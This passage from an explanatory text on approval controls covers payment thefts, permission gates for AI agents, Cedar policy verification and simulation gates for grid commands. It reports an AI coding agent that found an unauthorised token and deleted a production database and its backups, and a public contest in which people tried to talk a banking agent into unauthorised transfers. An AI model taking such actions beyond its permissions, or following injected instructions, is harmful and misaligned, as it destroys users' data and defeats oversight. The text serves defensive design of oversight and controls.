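z₁ = k₁ + 2c·f(1) and z₂ = k₂ − c·f(2).

The sum is (k₁ + k₂) + c(2f(1) − f(2)) = k + cs, a valid signature, and neither signer has learned s. Practical protocols add steps that stop a dishonest signer from manipulating the random numbers. The signature looks like any other and does not show who took part, so the firm needs a separate log to satisfy rule C4.

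Both methods guarantee that no transaction goes through without the signature of at least one honest signer, provided that nobody can forge a signature and a thief has fewer than t keys or shares. Since c depends on m, nobody can move the signatures to a different transaction. But the guarantee covers only the data people signed, which may not be what they thought they were signing.

### How much a second approver helps

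Suppose each approver misses a wrong payment with probability m = 5%. A single approver then lets through 1 in 20 wrong payments. If two approvers err independently, both miss a wrong payment with probability m² = 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

Now suppose both read the same screen, and with probability r the screen shows a wrong payment as a correct one. Neither can then notice anything, however careful they are. With t approvers, the chance of a wrongful release is

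r + (1 − r)mᵗ.

| Approvers | Screen always correct (r = 0) | Screen false in 2% of cases | Attacker controls the screen (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 100% |

Adding approvers cannot reduce the chance of approving an unauthorised payment below r, the chance that the screen they all rely on is false, just as adding pressure sensors cannot remove a fault they all share. If r is 2%, a third approver adds almost no protection. If an attacker controls the screen, even a second approver adds almost none.

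Approvers can also make each other less careful, even without an attack. If each relies on the other to check carefully, and each one's miss rate rises from 5% to 20% as a result, both will miss a wrong payment in 4% of cases, which is only slightly better than the 5% missed by one careful person working alone.

### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

Bangladesh's central bank kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them by sending instructions over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages. On 4 February 2016 an unauthorised user sent 35 instructions in the bank's name, totalling $951 million, according to a timeline by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ).

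| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Requested | $951 million |
| Not paid out | $850 million |
| Paid to a bank in Sri Lanka, which returned it | $20 million |
| Paid to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines | $81 million |

The figures for the two outgoing payments come from The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025), and the second line is the remainder of the $951 million. The four accounts at RCBC had been dormant since they were opened in May 2015.

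Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC and others in New York in 2019. Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019) summarises the complaint, which alleges that North Korean hackers broke into the bank's computers and created the fraudulent instructions there. Milbank (2020), a law firm on the defendants' side, describes the same allegation and adds that the money bound for the Philippines passed through four correspondent banks in the United States.

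SWIFT's authentication could not have stopped this. It identifies the bank system that sent a message, and according to the complaint, the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system. The software that banks use to send SWIFT messages can also require one user to create a message and another to release it, but an intruder who can act as both users can complete both steps alone. If the complaint is right, no employee decided to make any of the 35 payments, so nobody checked them, whatever the bank's procedures required.

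The bank also had a later check, a printer that made paper copies of its SWIFT messages, but the thieves had interfered with it. The date, Thursday 4 February, also helped them, because the weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, and most of the people who might have compared the messages with the bank's records were about to leave for two days.

The New York Fed, a separate approver with its own staff and computers, held back most of the money, but it was also lucky. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" matched a name on a US sanctions list, which led staff to look at the orders more closely. The thieves might have got much more if they had picked another branch.

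SWIFT had no common set of compulsory security controls for its customers' own computers at the time. It launched its Customer Security Programme later in 2016. The first version of the controls, from 2017, had 16 mandatory items and 11 advisory ones. Banks had to

- separate the computers that send SWIFT messages from the rest of the office network;
- require a second login factor;
- give operators only the permissions they need, and divide duties among them;
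- check that nobody had altered the software or the stored messages; and
- declare every year whether they complied.

The second factor is probably the most useful of these for maker-checker approval, because an intruder who has stolen both passwords still needs two physical devices. Controls on payments outside a bank's normal pattern were only advisory at first, although they would easily have flagged the 35 unexpected orders for almost a billion dollars.

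Recovering the stolen money through the courts has been slow. In February 2024 a New York appeals court dismissed three claims about wrongful taking of property but let the case against RCBC go ahead, according to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). In September 2025, more than nine years after the theft, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the $81 million from RCBC.

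### Bybit, February 2025

The thieves at Bangladesh Bank bypassed the human approvers, whereas at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, each approver personally approved the transaction used in the theft.

The exchange Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. The wallet, provided by Safe, required at least three people to sign each transaction, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a scheduled transfer to the hot wallet Bybit uses for daily business. The same day, Bybit (2025) announced that an attack had "masked the signing interface" and changed the logic of the wallet's program. The transaction had given the attackers control of the wallet, and they stole more than 400,000 ether and related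 tokens worth more than $1.5 billion. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean operation.

The wallet received enough valid signatures on exactly the transaction it executed, so the cryptography worked as designed. The human check failed for all the signers together, so r in the formula above was 1. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, they all saw the same false screen, including the chief executive, who signed last.

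What would have helped depends on which computer produced the false screen. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), a security firm's early analysis, attributed the false screen to the signers' own devices. A day later, The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) described an interim report by the security firm Sygnia that traced the attack to Safe. Bybit had commissioned Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, and announced that neither had found a breach of Bybit's systems. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe did not, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation also blamed a compromised machine belonging to one of Safe's developers. Giving every signer a new laptop would therefore not have helped, because each laptop would have loaded the same altered page.

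The signers had one more chance to notice the problem, because the hardware devices that held their keys had small screens of their own. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those screens. The criticism is fair but harsh, since such devices often show a complicated transaction as a string of code that few people can read.

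Trail of Bits compares the Bybit theft with earlier ones at WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million). At Radiant, in October 2024, the screen showed a legitimate transaction while the hardware devices received a different one. CertiK notes that neither manual reviews of the screen nor software that simulates a transaction's effects revealed the fraud. A simulation can reveal this kind of fraud only if it runs on the data that the device will sign.

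Bybit has recovered little of the stolen money. In August 2026 it announced that it had sued North Korea in a US court and obtained an injunction freezing some of the stolen assets (Bybit, 2026). It had recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, which together make up about 5% of the loss.

### What the approvers needed

Both thefts met a rule requiring a set number of approvals. At Bangladesh Bank, the approvals did not have to come from separate people, and at Bybit, the approvers all relied on the same source of information. An independent approver needs a separate login, a separate device and a separate way to find out what the payment is. For a bank transfer, this could mean phoning the supplier on a number from the original contract, not the number in the email that announced a new bank account. For a wallet, at least one signer could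 decode the transaction on a different machine, using software from a different supplier.

The approval must also cover exactly what the system will execute. A signature on the transaction data stops anyone from replacing the data afterwards, but it doesn't show that the data match what the approver read on the screen. For that, the approver's own equipment has to work out the description from the data and display it in enough detail to distinguish a transfer from a change to the wallet's program.

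If one of Bybit's signers had checked the transaction with a second decoder, they would probably have seen that the "transfer" changed the program. But a signer still has to read the decoder's output and could dismiss it, as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings.

Bybit could also have relied less on its signers. The cold wallet had one routine job, sending ether to the hot wallet. If its program had refused everything else, the false screen would not have mattered, because the program would have checked the actual transaction. The owners sometimes need to change the program, and for this they could require more signatures and a two-day delay, so that anyone who notices an unexpected change has time to cancel it. This combines a hard block with least privilege. It makes the cold wallet less flexible, and it would not protect the hot wallet, which has to send money quickly to many addresses.

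### An AI model as the checker

If an AI agent creates payments, a second model could act as the checker. It would not get tired during a long queue, and it could read every page of every invoice. As with a model that checks an agent in a plant, its value depends on how often it and the agent are wrong about the same cases.

Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment in 5% of cases, and the checker, judging the same cases, would also be wrong in 5%. Let e be this error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both always fail together. The chance that both are wrong is

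e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Correlation ρ | Wrong payments released |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 138 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of wrong payments. Two copies of one model with the same instructions and documents are likely to be near the bottom of the table. Models from different developers may do better, but they have probably learned from much of the same text, so it isn't safe to assume that ρ is zero.

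A bank can measure how often both models fail together by giving them the same cases, for which it knows the right answers, and counting the joint failures. The cases should include forged invoices and documents with hidden instructions. If the models never fail together in n cases, the true rate could still be about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no joint failure is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or roughly 5%. To support a claim that both models fail in at most 1 in 400 cases, the bank therefore needs at least 1,200 cases without a joint failure. The result holds only for cases like those in the test, so it does not cover a thief who keeps trying invoices until one fools both models.

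What the checker reads may matter more than which model it uses. If it reads the agent's explanation and the same email, it is in the same position as Bybit's third signer. It should instead compare the finished payment with records the agent cannot change, such as the company's purchase orders and its list of suppliers' accounts. A hidden instruction in the email then never reaches the checker.

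An ordinary program can do much of this comparison without a language model. It can test whether the account number matches the one on file, and, like a pressure switch, it is immune to hidden instructions. A model is more useful for questions that require reading, such as whether the goods on the invoice are the ones the company ordered. The model should be able to refuse a payment but not override the program, and payments to new accounts should go to a person who can phone the supplier.

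The checker also needs its own signing key, which the agent cannot access, as in the signed approvals that developers now propose for AI agents. If a bank runs both models under one administrator's account, they are no more separate than Nadia and Omar would be if one person held both their passwords.

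## Permission rules for AI agents in cloud network operations

A bank can hold a payment until a second person has looked at it, but the operator of a large computer network often can't wait that long. According to Malik (2026), *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a fault may spread within seconds, while an engineer needs minutes or hours to find and fix it. Cloud companies therefore want AI agents to deal with faults without asking a person about every step, and they rely on permission rules to limit what the agents can do.

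*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that Microsoft applies to more than 20 agents in the networks of hundreds of data centres. The agents diagnose faults, for example by reading the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic. One wrong router setting can cause an outage across a whole region.

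### Whose permissions the agent has

If an agent had its own fixed permissions, a trainee could use it to do things the trainee isn't allowed to do. If it instead took on the permissions of whoever was using it, an instruction hidden in an incident report could lead it to misuse any of a senior engineer's permissions.

Microsoft's agents therefore carry a combined identity. Each request contains a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident the agent is working on. If U, A and C are the sets of actions that these three permit, the agent may perform only the actions in all of them:

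U ∩ A ∩ C.

Suppose an engineer called Priya may read and change routers everywhere, the agent may only read them, and the incident is in data centre dc2. The agent may then read routers in dc2. The log records both Priya and the agent, so somebody is accountable for each action.

The combined identity limits what a hidden instruction can do, but it does not stop the agent from following one. It also requires the person to be logged in, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when faults occur at night. A token that stays valid for months would solve this, but anyone who found it could also use it. If one agent acts on another's output, a mistake or a hidden instruction can pass between them, and separate rules for each agent do not fully address this.

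### One request through five layers

Priya asks the agent why a link in dc2 is losing data. The agent requests permission to read the status of a router's network port. The gate first verifies both identities and then applies five layers of rules. These rules resemble Malik and colleagues' samples.

| Layer | Rule | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The person must belong to an approved group | Priya is in network operations |
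| Tool | The agent may use the service that describes the network | It is using that service |
| Function | The agent may read a port's status but not update settings | It wants to read a status |
| Parameter | The data centre's name must start with dc1-, dc2- or dc3- | The name is dc2-east |
| Context | An incident must be open, and the agent may access at most 10 devices | The incident is open, and this is the third device |

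Every layer permits the request, so the gate releases it. The agent finds a wrong setting and tries to correct it with the update function. The gate blocks this at the third layer because the agent's permissions don't include the change, although Priya could make it herself.

Most refusals at Microsoft came from the parameter layer. Without it, an agent with permission to query devices could list every device in the network. The parameter rules are text patterns. One of the paper's samples forbids an update if the environment's name matches `prod-.*`, meaning "prod-" followed by anything, but this would not match "production-east". A list of permitted names, as in the table, is safer because it blocks any name that someone forgot to include.

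Each team that runs a tool writes the rules for it in a text file, and a reviewer has to approve every change. Microsoft adopted this arrangement in the fourth month. The median time to change a rule then fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Approved changes, including any mistaken ones, take effect within 30 seconds.

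These files are also the permission table, which the agents should not be able to change. But according to one table in the paper, agents may write to development systems, subject to each tool's rules. If those systems include the store of rule files, an agent could propose wider permissions for itself, and the reviewer would be the only protection.

### Fixed procedures for changes

An agent can change a router only through a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. In Clark and Wilson's terms, a playbook is a certified procedure. Microsoft has more than 60 playbooks, and each runs under its own identity and can write only to the systems its task requires.

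Riskier changes need more authority. For changes to settings, the system grants extra permissions for at most eight hours, and an agent can use them only through a playbook. A change to production (the systems customers depend on) needs approval from several people for that single operation, and an agent cannot start the approval process. If dc2 serves customers, the agent can recommend a playbook, but Priya has to request the approvals.

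A playbook's steps are predictable, but the agent still influences which playbook runs and on which router. A well-tested restart does as much damage as an improvised one if the router is healthy. The playbook should therefore check that the fault exists before it changes anything.

It is also unclear how strictly Microsoft separates proposing from executing. In his other paper, Malik describes an "execution agent" that applies repairs and adapts to the results. At the higher levels of autonomy, it handles approved kinds of fault without human involvement. The two accounts are compatible if this agent only starts playbooks, but not if it changes the repair procedure while running it, because the procedure is then no longer fixed.

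### Eight months without an unauthorised write

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months. The gate blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra permissions. The rate of false denials, in which the gate refuses a legitimate operation, was 0.3%. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and no more than 8.1 milliseconds for 99% of requests, so the delay is too short to justify omitting them.

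The figures come from the company that built and runs the system, and those on activity are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, agents and playbooks together perform thousands of operations a day. The results list 450 agent operations a day, plus 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs over a "measurement period" of unstated length. If that period is the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day, and each run would have to count as more than 250 operations for the daily total to reach even 2,000.

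This makes the 47 blocked attempts hard to interpret. They could amount to one in 2,300 operations or one in 76 messages. Some were probably mistakes rather than attacks, since Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly try to use tools they don't have.

The absence of unauthorised writes is a weaker result than it sounds, because it is close to guaranteed. The agents have no permission to write to routers, so an agent could do so only if the gate malfunctioned or the agent found a way round it. The paper is inconsistent about whether agents can write to other systems. One table lists them as read-only, while another lists them as able to write to telemetry and development systems. Any write that the rules allow counts as authorised, however much harm it does.

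The error rate of the agents' repairs would be more useful to know. Malik's other paper reports that the system acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and that customers noticed none of these actions. The permission rules presumably allowed all of them.

### Verifying the policy engine

The program that evaluates the rules can have bugs. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to verify completely. Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), comes fairly close to this for the part of a gate that makes the decision.

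A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It specifies an actor (the "principal"), an action and a resource, and it can add conditions. For a request q, let P(q) be the set of permit policies that q satisfies and F(q) the set of forbid policies that it satisfies. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, define it, the engine allows q exactly when

P(q) ≠ ∅ and F(q) = ∅.

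With no policies, P(q) is empty, so the engine denies every request. The order of the policies does not affect the decision. Adding a forbid policy can only reduce what the engine allows, so a security team can set a prohibition that no other team's permit policy can override.

Here is a short example for agents that may drain a link, which means moving its traffic elsewhere before a repair:

```
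permit (
  principal in Role::"link-repair",
  action == Action::"drainLink",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.datacentre == "dc2" &&
  context.incidentOpen &&
  context.devicesAffected <= 10
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"drainLink",
  resource
)
unless { resource.backupInService };
```

The first policy lets agents with the link-repair role drain links in dc2 during an incident, if doing so affects at most 10 devices. The second forbids anyone from draining a link whose backup is out of service. Suppose an agent with the right role asks to drain a link in dc2 during an incident.

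| Devices affected | Backup link | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | In service | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Allow |
| 12 | In service | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Refuse |
| 4 | Out of service | Satisfied | Satisfied | Refuse |
| 4 | No record | Satisfied | Error | Allow |

In the last row, the database has no entry for the backup link, so the forbid policy produces an error, and Cedar ignores policies that produce errors. The permit policy still applies, so the agent is allowed to drain a link that has no known backup. An error in a forbid policy can therefore let a request through. The remedy here is to move `resource.backupInService` into the conditions of the permit policy, where an error caused by a missing entry leads to a refusal.

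Cedar has a validator that finds most such mistakes in advance. The author provides a schema, which describes the data and lists which entries are optional. The validator then rejects any policy that uses an optional entry without first checking that it exists. This works only if the real data match the schema, and even then a calculation can cause an error by producing a number too large for Cedar to store.

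*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS checked the engine. The developers first wrote a simple model of it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the model, including that it refuses by default, a forbid policy always prevails, the order of policies doesn't matter, and evaluation always finishes. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could have made it run forever.

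The version that customers use is a separate program written in Rust, a faster language. It has nearly 16,000 lines, compared with about 1,700 for the model, and nobody has proved it correct. Instead, the developers generate millions of random policies and requests every day and compare the two programs' results. This and related tests found 21 more bugs. Six were in the part that makes decisions, and a proof about the model alone would not have revealed them.

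None of this shows that the policies themselves are right. Cedar has a second tool for checking them, which turns a set of policies into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then look for a request that one version of the policies allows and another refuses. If no such request exists, the two versions are equivalent. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability result does not apply because the tool analyses fixed policies in a language without loops.

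The tool can find mistakes that a reviewer might overlook. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that offers bulk discounts except on limited editions. Someone adds a condition to the exception, limiting it to orders of more than 200. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it now allows the discount on an order for 73 limited editions, which the old version denied. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive.

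Torlak (2026) proved in *SymCert* that five such analyses are sound (if the analysis finds no violation, none exists) and complete (every violation it reports is real). Both proofs assume that the solver works correctly. The version in use is again a Rust program that AWS tests against the proved one. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications, but no analysis can detect that an author wrote 500 and meant 50.

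### Cedar as a gate for tool calls

AWS has let customers use Cedar to control AI agents' tool calls since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it. The gateway also removes any tool that the policies would always refuse from the list the agent sees, which makes the model less likely to try it. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that policies have also been able to use Bedrock Guardrails, a separate set of AWS safety checks, since June. The proofs about Cedar do not cover those checks.

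Some of the facts that a policy relies on come from the agent itself. AWS points out that a customer's status comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, whereas the model fills in the quantity of an order. In the link example, the gate should count the affected devices itself. (Tracing where each value came from is a separate technique.)

Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample policy that lets a user called John issue refunds below $500. An agent working for John could issue ten refunds of $499, and the policy would allow each one. To limit the total, the surrounding software has to add up past refunds and supply the sum with every request.

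### A contest to mislead a banking agent

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested a similar gate against people trying to get past it. The agent carries a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. The software that runs the agent sends each tool call to the gate before carrying it out. The gate refuses the call if the passport lacks the permission, if a rule forbids the call, or if no policy covers it. The gate takes a median of 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke argues that no call can bypass the gate, assuming the software always consults it.

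For the test, Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The lowest of the five tiers had a permissive policy with high limits, and the highest had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize.

| | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Refusals by the gate | 5 | 1,911 |
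| Successful attempts | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

(Seven of the successes in the lowest tier came before the gate was fully connected.)

The model gave little protection by itself. In the lowest tier, it declined to request a transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, about a quarter, and nearly every transfer it requested went through. A bank that relied on the model alone would have lost money to most of these people.

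The result for the highest tier is much less informative. The policy there granted no permissions and set a limit of $0, so the gate had to refuse every transfer as long as its code worked. A better test would have given the agent legitimate payments to make, and counted how many legitimate and fraudulent payments got through.

The three middle tiers would be more interesting, since the gate allowed some calls there and refused others. By subtraction, it made about 1,940 decisions in those tiers and refused roughly 500, but the paper does not give the success rates. Uchibeke discloses that he founded the company that makes the gate. He also notes that participants chose their own tiers and mostly tried persuasion rather than technical attacks.

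### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It then found another token on a developer's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database.

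PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that this single command also deleted the backups stored with the database and took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS later recovered its data.

The token was valid for everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower permissions. On Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent got the same response an automated deployment script would have. The token was genuine and permitted deletion, so the command passed the checks on both identity and authority. The same command would have failed with a token limited to the test environment.

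Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it covered only databases that customers deleted on its website. The company kept that data for 48 hours, whereas a command from a program deleted data immediately. Another customer had lost a database on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to commands from programs. A delay like this works even when every permission is wrong, because it makes the action reversible.

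Crane reports that when someone asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Those rules were instructions to the model, and no gate enforced them.

A gateway like the one from AWS would not necessarily have helped either, because it checks only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can read a token from the disk and contact the hosting company directly. To prevent this, the developer's company has to keep its tokens in the gateway, where the agent can't read them. Microsoft's combined identity would have worked only if Railway had required it and refused a token on its own.

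### Permitted actions that do harm

Narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS, but an agent needs enough permissions to do its job, and a permitted action can still be harmful at a particular moment. In the first row of the link example, the policy allows an agent to drain a link because the backup is in service. Suppose the backup is already at 80% of capacity, and the drained link carries enough traffic to fill another 40%. Draining the link would bring the load on the backup to 120% of capacity, and customers would lose their connections even though the agent had followed every rule.

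The rule's author could add a condition that the two loads must fit on the backup link. This works for a single backup, but in a real network the traffic spreads over many routes, and an engineer elsewhere may be draining another link at the same time. Malik writes that before each repair, Microsoft's system checks which services a failure would affect, whether enough spare equipment is running, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the possible damage exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the repair and refers it to a person.

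Cedar can't calculate where the traffic will go, because it has no loops. Another program has to do that, and Cedar can only compare the result with a limit. Grid operators also have to predict flows when they take a line out of service, and they can simulate the effect before releasing the command.

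## Simulating a grid command before releasing it

Grid operators simulate an outage before switching off a line because its power will shift to other lines in proportions that nobody can guess from a map. Rafy's *TwinGridShield* (preprint, August 2026) builds this step into a gate for AI agents. The agent proposes a command, a program calculates the resulting state of the grid, and the gate releases the command only if that state is within fixed limits.

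*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an approval layer for language models that work on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. The layer's permission rules held in all 1,416 test runs, but they cover only which tools may run and whether an operator has approved, so an approved command could still overload a line.

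### The release rule

The agent can make only four requests: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one place (load shedding), or change nothing. It has no credentials for the equipment itself.

Let s be the estimated state of the grid, x the command, P(s, x) the predicted state afterwards and S the set of acceptable states. The rule is

G(x, s) = *release* if x is well formed and P(s, x) ∈ S, and *refuse* otherwise.

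A state belongs to S if

- the network is still in one piece and the flow equations have a solution;
- no line carries more than its rating;
- every generator is between its minimum and maximum output; and
- the disconnected load is below a total limit and below a separate limit for critical customers.

If the gate blocks a command, the grid stays as it is. The gate lists the limits the command would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

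Like an interlock's decision, the rule does not depend on the actor, or on anything the agent has read.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. P exactly predicts every quantity that S limits.

The guarantee follows from the three assumptions. A command is released only if P(s, x) is in S. The third assumption means that the grid ends up in that state, and the first two mean that no other command has reached the equipment. The first two amount to complete mediation, which careful engineering can achieve. The third is never exactly true of a real grid, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the model and measurements are.

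### Flows on a three-bus grid

Rafy's gate predicts flows with "DC power flow", a linear approximation that, despite its name, describes alternating current. It covers active power only and ignores losses and changes in voltage. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Each bus has a voltage angle, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the others. Power flows along a line from the larger angle to the smaller one, in proportion to the difference:

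f = BAθ and p = AᵀBAθ.

Here θ lists the angles, f the flows on the lines, and p the power that each bus feeds in (negative for a load). A has a row for each line, with 1 in the column of the bus where the line starts and −1 where it ends. B is a diagonal matrix of susceptances, which measure how readily each line carries power. The program uses p to solve the second equation for θ, then uses the first to calculate the flows.

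Take three buses joined in a triangle by equal lines, each rated at 80 MW. A generator at bus 1 supplies a measured load of 75 MW at bus 3, and bus 2 has neither a generator nor a load. Set θ₁ = 0 and choose units in which every susceptance is 1. The equations for buses 2 and 3 are then

2θ₂ − θ₃ = 0 and −θ₂ + 2θ₃ = −75,

so θ₂ = −25 and θ₃ = −50. The direct line from bus 1 to bus 3 carries 50 MW, and the longer route through bus 2 carries 25 MW.

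Now the agent asks to open line 1–2. Line 1–3 would then carry the whole load of 75 MW. This is below 80 MW, so the gate releases the command. But suppose the meter reads too low and the true load is 90 MW.

| | Line 1–2 | Line 2–3 | Line 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 75 MW, all lines closed | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Load 75 MW, line 1–2 open | none | 0 | 75 |
| Load 90 MW, all lines closed | 30 | 30 | 60 |
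| Load 90 MW, line 1–2 open | none | 0 | **90** |

Line 1–3 is now 12.5% over its rating. Nothing was overloaded before the command, so there was no sign that the reading was wrong. A wrong rating has the same effect. If line 1–3 can really carry only 70 MW, opening line 1–2 overloads it even when the load measurement is correct.

### What a safety margin costs

The obvious remedy is to release a command only if the predicted flow is below the rating by a set margin. A 10% margin lowers the limit to 72 MW, so the gate blocks the command to open line 1–2 at a measured load of 75 MW. This prevents the overload if the true load is 90 MW, but if the true load is 75 MW, it stops the repair crew from doing work that would have been safe.

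Suppose the true load is equally likely to be anywhere within 20% of the measured one.

| Measured load | True load | Chance of overload | No margin | 10% margin | 17% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 MW | 52 to 78 MW | 0 | Release | Release | Release |
| 70 MW | 56 to 84 MW | 14% | Release | Release | Refuse |
| 75 MW | 60 to 90 MW | 33% | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| 85 MW | 68 to 102 MW | 65% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

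Only the 17% margin rules out an overload, but at a measured 70 MW it blocks a command that would be safe six times out of seven.

No rule for releasing commands can avoid this trade-off. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the following argument in a draft paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose two grids both show 75 MW, but the true load is 75 MW in the first and 90 MW in the second, and the command is safe only in the first. A gate that has only this reading must release the command with the same probability, q, in both grids. It wrongly refuses with probability 1 − q in the first and wrongly releases with probability q in the second, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever q is. If the readings differ somewhat between the two grids, the sum can fall as low as 1 − δ, where δ runs from 0 (the readings are indistinguishable)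 to 1 (they can always be told apart). A better meter lowers this minimum by increasing δ, while changing the margin only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

### What the 14-bus experiment measured

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with five generators and a total of 20 lines and transformers. The test case has no realistic line ratings, so Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the line's normal flow, or 25 MW if that was higher.

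Each of the 1,000 trials had a slightly different load and one proposed command, which a program picked at random. The chance of an unsafe command was 84% in the 500 trials that stood for an agent under attack, and 6% in the rest. Each of four checks then judged the same commands.

| Check | Unsafe commands released in the 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
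| TwinGridShield | 0 |

None of the checks refused a safe command. TwinGridShield made 95% of its decisions within 0.44 milliseconds, but it would take longer on a real grid, which has thousands of buses.

The figure of 421 reflects a setting in the program. The experiment used no language model, so it does not show how often an injected instruction would lead a real agent to propose something dangerous.

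The zero was also predictable. Rafy classified commands as unsafe using the same flow equations, load, ratings and limits as the gate, so a command was unsafe exactly when the gate would refuse it. Any result other than zero would have meant a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the result as a check that the program applies its rule correctly. That check is worth having, but it is the same kind of evidence as the result from the banking contest's highest tier, where the policy forbade every transfer.

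The more useful test gave the gate inaccurate data about the grid. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount, up to a maximum. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than its rating in the model.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands released, wrong loads | Unsafe commands released, wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
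| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads did less damage than errors in the ratings because they partly cancelled out, with one bus drawing more than expected and its neighbour less. The rating errors were all in the same direction. This is the common-cause problem of safety systems again, and it is realistic because a utility that calculates all its ratings by one method may make the same error in all of them.

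The gate still allowed every safe command. For the ratings, this was inevitable, because lowering a line's true rating can make a safe command unsafe but cannot make an unsafe one safe. Rafy suggests margins as a remedy but does not test any.

Rafy also excluded trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the command. With ratings 20% too high, this removed 159 of 1,000 trials. In a grid with such errors, about one decision in six would have started from an overload that the gate could not detect, and the 30.09% figure does not cover those cases.

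### When the agent and the gate share false data

Rafy's errors were accidental, and the agent had no part in them. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a November follow-up, examines what happens when an attacker falsifies data that the agent and the gate both use.

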